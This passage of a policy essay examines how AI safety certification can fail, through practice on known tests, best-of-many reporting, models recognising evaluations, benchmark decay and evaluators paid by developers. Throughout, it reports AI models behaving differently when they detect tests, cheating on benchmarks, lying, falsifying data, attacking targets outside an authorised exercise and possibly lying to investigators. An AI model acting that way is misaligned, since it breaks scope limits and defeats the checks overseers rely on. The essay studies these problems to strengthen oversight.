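Suppose $\sigma_G$ is 10 points. On an unseen test, $\sigma_T$ might be 5, because the questions suit some systems better than others, and the correlation between the score and general safety is then 0.89. If publication and rewards raise $\sigma_T$ to 20, because some developers practise hard and others don't, the correlation drops to 0.45. It can fall further if the least safe developers practise most, as in the table. With a correlation of −0.5 between $G$ and $T$, the score has no linear relationship with general safety. If every developer gained the same amount from practice, though, the ranking would stay as good as before and only the pass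 mark would need to rise.

Real tests rarely let anyone separate $G$ from $T$, but comparing two tests of a similar fault helps somewhat. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its own test, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appears to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

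The gap between 0% and 12% shows how much a certificate for "staying within scope" could depend on whose test the certifier approved. It doesn't measure $T$, because the tests differ in several ways. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A smaller experiment suggests that a model can improve on one kind of test and hardly at all elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tempting opportunities to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of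 days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Developers can check whether a model has improved only on a particular test by also testing it on material held back from training. When OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that had not been used to generate training data. A large gap between the results for the two halves would suggest that Astra had learned to resist the attacks it was trained on rather than attacks in general. A certifier could require developers to report the results for both halves.

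### Reporting the best result

A developer can also raise its score without changing the model, by taking the test repeatedly and reporting only the best result. Selective reporting of this kind distorted Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known chatbot rankings, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In the paper's simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

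On the scale the Arena uses, a lead of 100 points predicts that a model will win

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-100/400}} \approx 64\%$$

of its contests. Some of that lead could be real, because the versions may differ in quality. However, the researchers also submitted private versions to the actual site and found that a developer could gain an advantage with identical or nearly identical models.

If ten versions of a system are identical and the errors in their scores are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations too high. On the agent benchmark LiveMCPBench, luck alone would add about eight points.

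Choosing the safest of ten versions before release is good practice, and a certifier shouldn't discourage it. But the certifier shouldn't rely on the score used to choose that version, because selection favors versions that scored well by luck. A fresh test of the chosen version removes this bias. The evaluator also has to control the number of attempts, because a developer with a copy of the test can run it privately as often as it likes and then truthfully report that it made one "official" run.

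### Recognising the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen obtained US certificates for diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015.

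Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment. Two Volkswagen models met the limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within it. The EPA certifies each model year separately, so Volkswagen had passed repeatedly with the same deception.

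Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it. A model with evaluation awareness recognises when it is being tested and may then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models in the families it studied were better at detecting tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts in a few months.

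#### How often it happens

Most measurements count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's system card, a November 2026 OpenAI study described in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026), and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the Anthropic card.

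| Model | Setting | Share with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models | Test of whether agents respect warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, at the lower effort setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated replies to past coding tasks at OpenAI | 9.6% |
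| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Various models | The original coding sessions | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's automated audits | 32% |

Anthropic's figures measure something different from the others. Its investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test, and count a transcript only if those signs connect to a choice the model makes. A model can show such signs internally without writing about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for them in six models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

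A certification scheme needs a rule for inconclusive evaluations, which should not count as passes. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so clearly recognised them as tests, according to a passage from the system card that Willison quotes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for the same reason. Apollo did report on Astra, which falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one simulated task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that, with Astra's awareness of being tested so high and only three days for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

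#### What it does to the results

A high rate of evaluation awareness doesn't by itself mean that a score is wrong, because the model might have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic found that awareness had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. The effect can also vary between successive models. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate in one environment from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%.

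Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction $a$ of the test runs. If evaluators observe misbehaviour at a rate $m$, the rate in the runs it didn't recognise is

$$\frac{m}{1-a}$$

At Astra's recognition rate of 50.6%, the true rate would be about twice the observed one, and at 83.7% it would be about six times as high. These corrections are tolerable if the observed rate is tiny, but they assume that recognition is equally likely in every scenario and that evaluators can detect it. A model that recognises all the most dangerous scenarios could score perfectly on them and still behave terribly in use, even if it recognises few scenarios overall.

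Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test awareness directly by suppressing internal signs of it in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially going along with misuse. That might mean ordinary tests make the model look safer than it is. Or suspicion might be part of how the model spots harmful requests, in which case it would also help in real use.

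Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In the OpenAI study that Infobae describes, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar cases from real coding sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The study covered only six models, and the researchers matched the test and real cases only approximately. Still, the results show that tests don't always make a model look better than it does in real use.

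A certifier also should not excuse bad behaviour because the model treated its setting as a simulation. Astra often treated that as a possibility in AISI's exercise, sometimes for good reasons. But models can get this wrong, unlike Volkswagen's software, which could detect when it was on the road. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real targets.

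### Changing the system after certification

An evaluator may never test the version that people use. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This probably made the test more cautious, since testing a stronger version is more likely to reveal a dangerous capability. But testing an early version can overstate how well safeguards work, because later training can weaken a refusal that worked in the test.

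The product can also change when the model does not. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that works continuously has more chances to do damage than one that answers a question and stops. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A certificate that named only the underlying model would cover both, even though Mythos would be much more useful to an attacker.

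Published evaluation results can change after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra system card on three dates, and one revision corrected health results that a misconfigured test had produced. The company also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. These public corrections are reasonable, but a certificate that cites "the system card" without a date could later refer to different evidence from what the certifier read.

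### How quickly tests wear out

A certificate can become less informative over time even if the system doesn't change, because the test behind it gets worse. The best-documented cases are capability tests.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real software. To create it, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it published a set of 500 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that one of its models could not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (82 problems), mostly in tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate in the whole set is probably lower, because the model had failed these problems, but those 82 mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

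A model that had never seen the answers should therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that all three models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a certifier had set a pass mark of 90%, it might have passed only models that had learned the answers.

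In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied existing solutions. Hyrax (2026) cites research by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once it could not look up answers. Hyrax is a secondary source, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

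FrontierMath is less vulnerable to leaks because Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, keeps nearly all of its questions private. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions, but in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which says the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

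A test with sound questions can still become too easy. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The best AI score was then 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on different software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. A certificate based on the March score would have been badly out of date by July. A certificate would also need to specify the software, since Astra's two scores differed by 37 points.

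#### What carries over to safety tests

A test task that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable. On a coding leaderboard this is only an annoyance for the developer, but on a test of dangerous hacking skills it makes the model look safer than it is. Leaked answers exaggerate the danger on a hacking test, but on a test of refusals they also make the model look safer than it is.

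The speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 applies most directly to certificates that depend on a model being unable to do something. Good behaviour has no such automatic trend, since a more capable model may be more or less willing to misbehave. But behavioural tests still become outdated. Infobae, drawing on OpenAI's account of its methods, reports that a test environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as models get better at noticing inconsistencies.

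Safety tests also reach their ceilings. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads contains malicious instructions, because recent models had saturated them. High safety scores are still valuable, and small differences between them can matter. On a newer test of indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% and Astra resisted 99.79%. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's, but an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would still expect to succeed about twice. When a safety test is near its ceiling, a certifier needs more and harder cases to tell two good systems apart.

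### Secret and rotating questions

Keeping the questions secret removes most of the reward for practice. In the example of the three developers, a week spent practicing for unknown questions adds nothing to $T$, so B and C have to do the general work or fail. After the Volkswagen affair, the EPA similarly told manufacturers that it would also test cars under conditions it did not announce.

Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks. OpenAI calls privately written tasks with expert grading "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Fewer outsiders can find mistakes, and many mistakes in FrontierMath survived expert vetting. Someone also has to be trusted with the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems, which would be hard to defend if the score decided who got a certificate. And unless the evaluator runs the model in a sealed environment,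 the developer may see the questions in its own logs the first time anyone uses them.

A scheme can limit leaks by replacing the questions regularly, but this takes considerable work. OpenAI's reviewers made about 5,100 assessments to produce the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 of the problems were still faulty. Repeating this every quarter would take more than 20,000 assessments a year for a single test. AI reviewers could reduce this work. In OpenAI's second audit, they found broadly the same faults as the engineers, though they missed some.

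Rotation also makes scores hard to compare over time. If the average falls from 90% to 85%, the models may be worse or the new questions harder. Certifiers can reuse some old questions to compare versions, but those are the most likely to have leaked. Neither secrecy nor rotation prevents a model from detecting that it is being tested, since a new question can look as artificial as an old one.

### Testing in realistic settings

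Road testing exposed Volkswagen because the cars' software could not detect that emissions were being measured. AI developers can come close to this by replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did to forecast ChatGPT's behaviour. For the Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge comparing pairs of sessions mistook the simulated Astra session for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

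Astra's rate of visible test awareness was 9.6% in this exercise, compared with 41% or more in Apollo's artificial scenarios and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI dropped every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Visible awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, so this result is better evidence than a perfect score on a well-known test.

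Like the ChatGPT forecasts, this method is limited because outsiders lack access and serious hazards are rare. Varying real-world conditions also make its results less precise. When the EU began to require road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road measurements are less exact. An AI certifier might similarly have to accept a wider margin of error to get a more relevant test.

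Monitoring after release avoids the artificial setting. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use of tools for misbehaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as complementary methods with different weaknesses. A certificate could require all three, but monitoring can detect harm only after people have started using the system.

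Outsiders are beginning to check whether OpenAI's tests are realistic enough. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people there for four months. That is 24 person-months of work, compared with the three days Apollo had for Astra.

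### When to recertify

Retesting catches changes that the original certificate could not cover. How often to do it depends on how often the system changes in ways that affect safety. Suppose such changes arrive at random, on average $\lambda$ times a month, and the certifier retests every $m$ months. The share of the time that the system in use matches the version last tested is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda m}}{\lambda m}$$

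With one material change every two months on average, this gives:

| Time between tests | Tests per year | Time that the certificate matches the system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 17% |
| 6 months | 2 | 32% |
| 3 months | 4 | 52% |
| 1 month | 12 | 79% |

Under these assumptions, a certificate would be out of date about two-thirds of the time with the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports, and about half the time with AIUC-1's quarterly tests. Testing after every material change would take about six tests a year, half as many as monthly testing, and the certificate would be out of date only while a test was under way.

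The developer would have to report its changes honestly, and the scheme would have to define which changes are "material". These should include new model weights, new tools, wider permissions, looser safeguards or a product such as dots that lets the model run unattended, but not a corrected spelling mistake in the interface. Changes to the model's written instructions fall between these cases, because they can take minutes to make but may alter its behaviour a good deal. Rerunning the main tests automatically could be enough for most of them.

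A deep assessment after every change is not feasible. Six assessments a year on the scale of Apollo's would occupy 12 people full time for a single developer, and each would take twice as long as the average gap between changes. A workable scheme would need quick reruns after each material change and a deep assessment when a new model or a much more autonomous product appears.

Fixed expiry dates are still useful, because a test can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators could lose their licences if new technology makes their methods obsolete. Evaluators should likewise check that a test is still sound before using it again to renew a certificate. Repeating a test helps little if the product can detect it, as happened with Volkswagen's yearly certificates.

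Frequent recertification could also slow down repairs. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw should not have to wait for an evaluator before fixing it, or lose its certificate for fixing it immediately. The scheme could let developers release urgent safety fixes at once if they notify the certifier and submit the new version for testing within a few days.

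## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Regular retesting would give evaluators a steady income, but if developers pick their own evaluators, that income depends on not upsetting those developers. Most audited industries work this way. The best evidence on whether this distorts results comes from an experiment involving factories in western India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

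### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. The regulator in effect kept an approved list of auditors. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports.

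But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
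2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The results below combine all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

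| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of "within the limit" reports that were false | About 34% | About 8% |

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Under the old rules, 73% of the reported readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

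Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved rather than replacing bad auditors with good ones. All the auditors were on the approved list throughout.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

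The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was just above the limit. Someone who looked only at compliance would have concluded that the reform did nothing for the environment.

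### What carries over to AI

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year and jumped when the bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits, and back-checks would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. A government that copied only the central fund should not expect Gujarat's results.

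The same conflict of interest arises in AI evaluation, but back-checks are harder. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Two honest AI evaluators can get quite different scores, as the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench showed. A useful back-check would need the original model version, settings and logs. It could reveal made-up results or careless marking, but would miss any hazard that the original test missed.

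The small number of AI developers also makes random checks less of a threat. If each job has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that an evaluator who cheats on $n$ jobs faces at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

The figure is 89% for ten jobs but only 36% for two. An AI regulator could easily afford to repeat part of every major assessment, and probably should.

Gujarat's regulator also had real power over the plants, whereas most current AI schemes leave it to the developer to act on a bad report. California's November report recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters, much like the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model.

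Even under threat of closure, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants were the most likely to skip it. A voluntary AI scheme would presumably miss more of the developers it most needs to evaluate. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

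### The credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised a small group of them, and financial rules came to rely on their ratings. Bond sellers usually paid for the ratings. Before the crash of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor.

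Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the business relationship affected the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex loan securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

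Neither study is an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so other differences between the agencies or the teams could explain part of the results. But a difference in the two agencies' methods would not obviously explain why the gap grows with the amount of business at stake.

An official list may make this problem worse. When any listed agency's rating satisfies the rules, an issuer loses little by choosing the most lenient agency. The same would apply to AI certificates if courts or buyers treated every IVO as equally good.

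The reforms after the crash mostly still let issuers choose their rating agency. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay up front, and later legislation restricted the other services that agencies could sell to their clients. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Trying three evaluators

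Letting developers choose their evaluators can do harm even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example of 100 systems, Test A passed 40% of the 20 flawed ones and 90% of the 80 sound ones, so 10% of the certified systems were flawed.

Now suppose a developer may hire three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and show only a pass. A flawed system fails all three with probability $0.6^3$, so the chance that it passes at least once is

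$$1 - 0.6^3 = 78.4\%$$

Almost every sound system (99.9%) also passes at least once. About 15.7 flawed systems and 79.9 sound ones now get certificates, so the share of certified systems that are flawed rises from 10% to about 16%. Most of the benefit of testing is lost, even though no evaluator has lied or lowered its standards.

The extra evaluations are only harmful because the developer can hide the failures. If a certifier saw all three results, it could use them to make better decisions:

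| Rule for granting a certificate | Flawed systems certified | Sound systems certified | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 8.0 | 72.0 | 10% |
| Any pass out of three | 15.7 | 79.9 | 16% |
| At least two passes out of three | 7.0 | 77.8 | 8% |
| Three passes out of three | 1.3 | 58.3 | 2% |

Requiring two passes lets through fewer flawed systems than a single evaluation does, and certifies more of the sound ones. A scheme could get this benefit by making developers register each evaluation before it begins, so that they cannot hide a bad result.

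California's AB 1405 doesn't require developers to disclose every audit, so a developer could commission three and mention only one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would see every IVO's report, but a developer could still ask around beforehand and hire the IVO that seems most lenient.

The 16% also depends on the evaluators making independent errors. If all three use the same approved test and miss the same flaws, a developer gains nothing by trying more of them. But one evaluator that passes everybody does more damage than three honest ones, because every developer with a failing system could go there, and the flawed share would return to 20%.

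### The dispute over a market in evaluators

Some advocates want developers to keep the choice of evaluator because they expect competition to improve evaluation. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. AI companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, which write detailed rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations. The regulators have a commercial reason to invent cheaper or better ways to do this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and expresses the hope that competition will reveal new ways to govern with the help of AI.

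In the model, government oversight is meant to prevent leniency. According to an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators can compete on things like price and convenience without lowering safety, because the government holds constant how far they must achieve public goals.

Regulatory markets work only if the government can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the required outcomes. The government can do this for something like emissions, but several years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence of whether an evaluator was careful. Hadfield and Clark themselves do not think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

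Andrew Freedman is the best-known advocate of a form of approved-list certification built around independent verification organizations (IVOs). He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored an earlier version of California's IVO bill, according to the California State Assembly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which developers who opt in receive a trusted signal and "legal clarity."

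Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They point out that the public learned how AI models had broken into other companies only because the developers chose to disclose it. They add that most of the relevant experts work for the developers. A market in verification, they argue, would pay more of these experts to work elsewhere and give insurers a basis for covering AI risks.

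Those are good arguments for independent evaluation, but they do not show that developers should choose the evaluator. Freedman and Hadfield compare IVOs to the institutions that check aircraft, drugs and company accounts. Government agencies approve aircraft and drugs, and manufacturers cannot shop for a different agency. Companies do pick and pay their financial auditors, but the reliability of that arrangement is in question.

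Scholl thinks a market for IVOs would fail for the same reason the rating agencies did. IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost, because "anything else is bad business". He adds that Fathom's plan drops the private regulator's power to impose penalties, so an IVO that objected to a client's conduct could do little except withhold approval and lose the income. Joining in had made commercial sense for the rating agencies, since any penalty would come about a decade later and would not threaten their survival.

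Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more optimistic. King argues that no developer will want an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and that an IVO with shoddy work would lose its licence. The first argument hardly addresses Scholl's concern, which is that developers will choose IVOs for speed and price over safety. The threat of losing a licence is a better answer, but it helps only to the extent that officials are willing to revoke one.

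The Gujarat results mostly support Scholl on incentives. But he goes too far in saying that a market will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, though that premium was clearly too weak to keep the audits honest.

Scholl also says that assigning evaluators at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. But in Gujarat, auditors still competed for the accuracy bonus even though plants had no say in who audited them. An AI regulator could likewise give more work, or better pay, to evaluators that find more of the flaws it deliberately puts in test models. Gujarat's auditors all followed a standard procedure, so nobody knows whether this would encourage new methods as well as careful use of old ones.

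### Access without payment

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has gone unusually far in avoiding developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, refuses donations made or directed by frontier company employees, and does not charge for risk assessments. This makes hiring harder, because METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and must compete with AI companies for them, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

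Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market rate, because evaluators should be paid properly. It refuses any pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

METR's experience suggests that refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR cannot examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records unless the developer gives it access. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that "limited access" to information made the results of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model hard to interpret. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters.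 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to give them access again.

METR says in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for strong relationships influenced the design of the exercise. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement. METR also removed some details that supported its main claims, and did not note every removal. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but did not ask for their approval.

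In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR depended on the developer in another way. It used free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative of the attacking model, read the agents' messages. According to The Next Web, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Even so, the inquiry revealed the scale of the incident, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. Dependence on a developer therefore makes a lenient report more likely, but not certain.

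#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the employees who talk to them. In October 2026, a dispute broke out after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote in a post that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

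Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers worry that the company will use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, and that former colleagues will be afraid to speak.

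OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, but it did not say publicly what the breach was. The company said in the same statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them. It has since signed agreements with four assessors.

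Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while talking to a respectable evaluator. But whichever account is right, staff who see three colleagues leave may become more cautious. An evaluator that relies on them for context could then learn less, even if the developer honors its contract.

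Clear rules would help both sides. A contract or statute could list what employees may tell an accredited evaluator and require a company to give written reasons before disciplining anyone for those conversations. California's November report proposes extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. That may help people who report wrongdoing, but most conversations with an evaluator are routine technical discussions.

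### Pooled funding and state assignment

The proposals for reform change different parts of the relationship, so it helps to separate choice, payment and access:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's usual contracts | Developer | Developer | Agreement with the developer |
| METR's assessments | Developer and METR | METR's donors | Agreement with the developer |
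| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Legal duty |
| Pooled funding | Not settled | Companies and governments, through a fund | Not settled |
| State assignment | State | Not settled | Not settled |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, to avoid repeating the mistakes of bond ratings. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The fund would let evaluators hire good staff without billing the companies they examine. It would suit evaluators like METR, which have to raise donations to stay independent.

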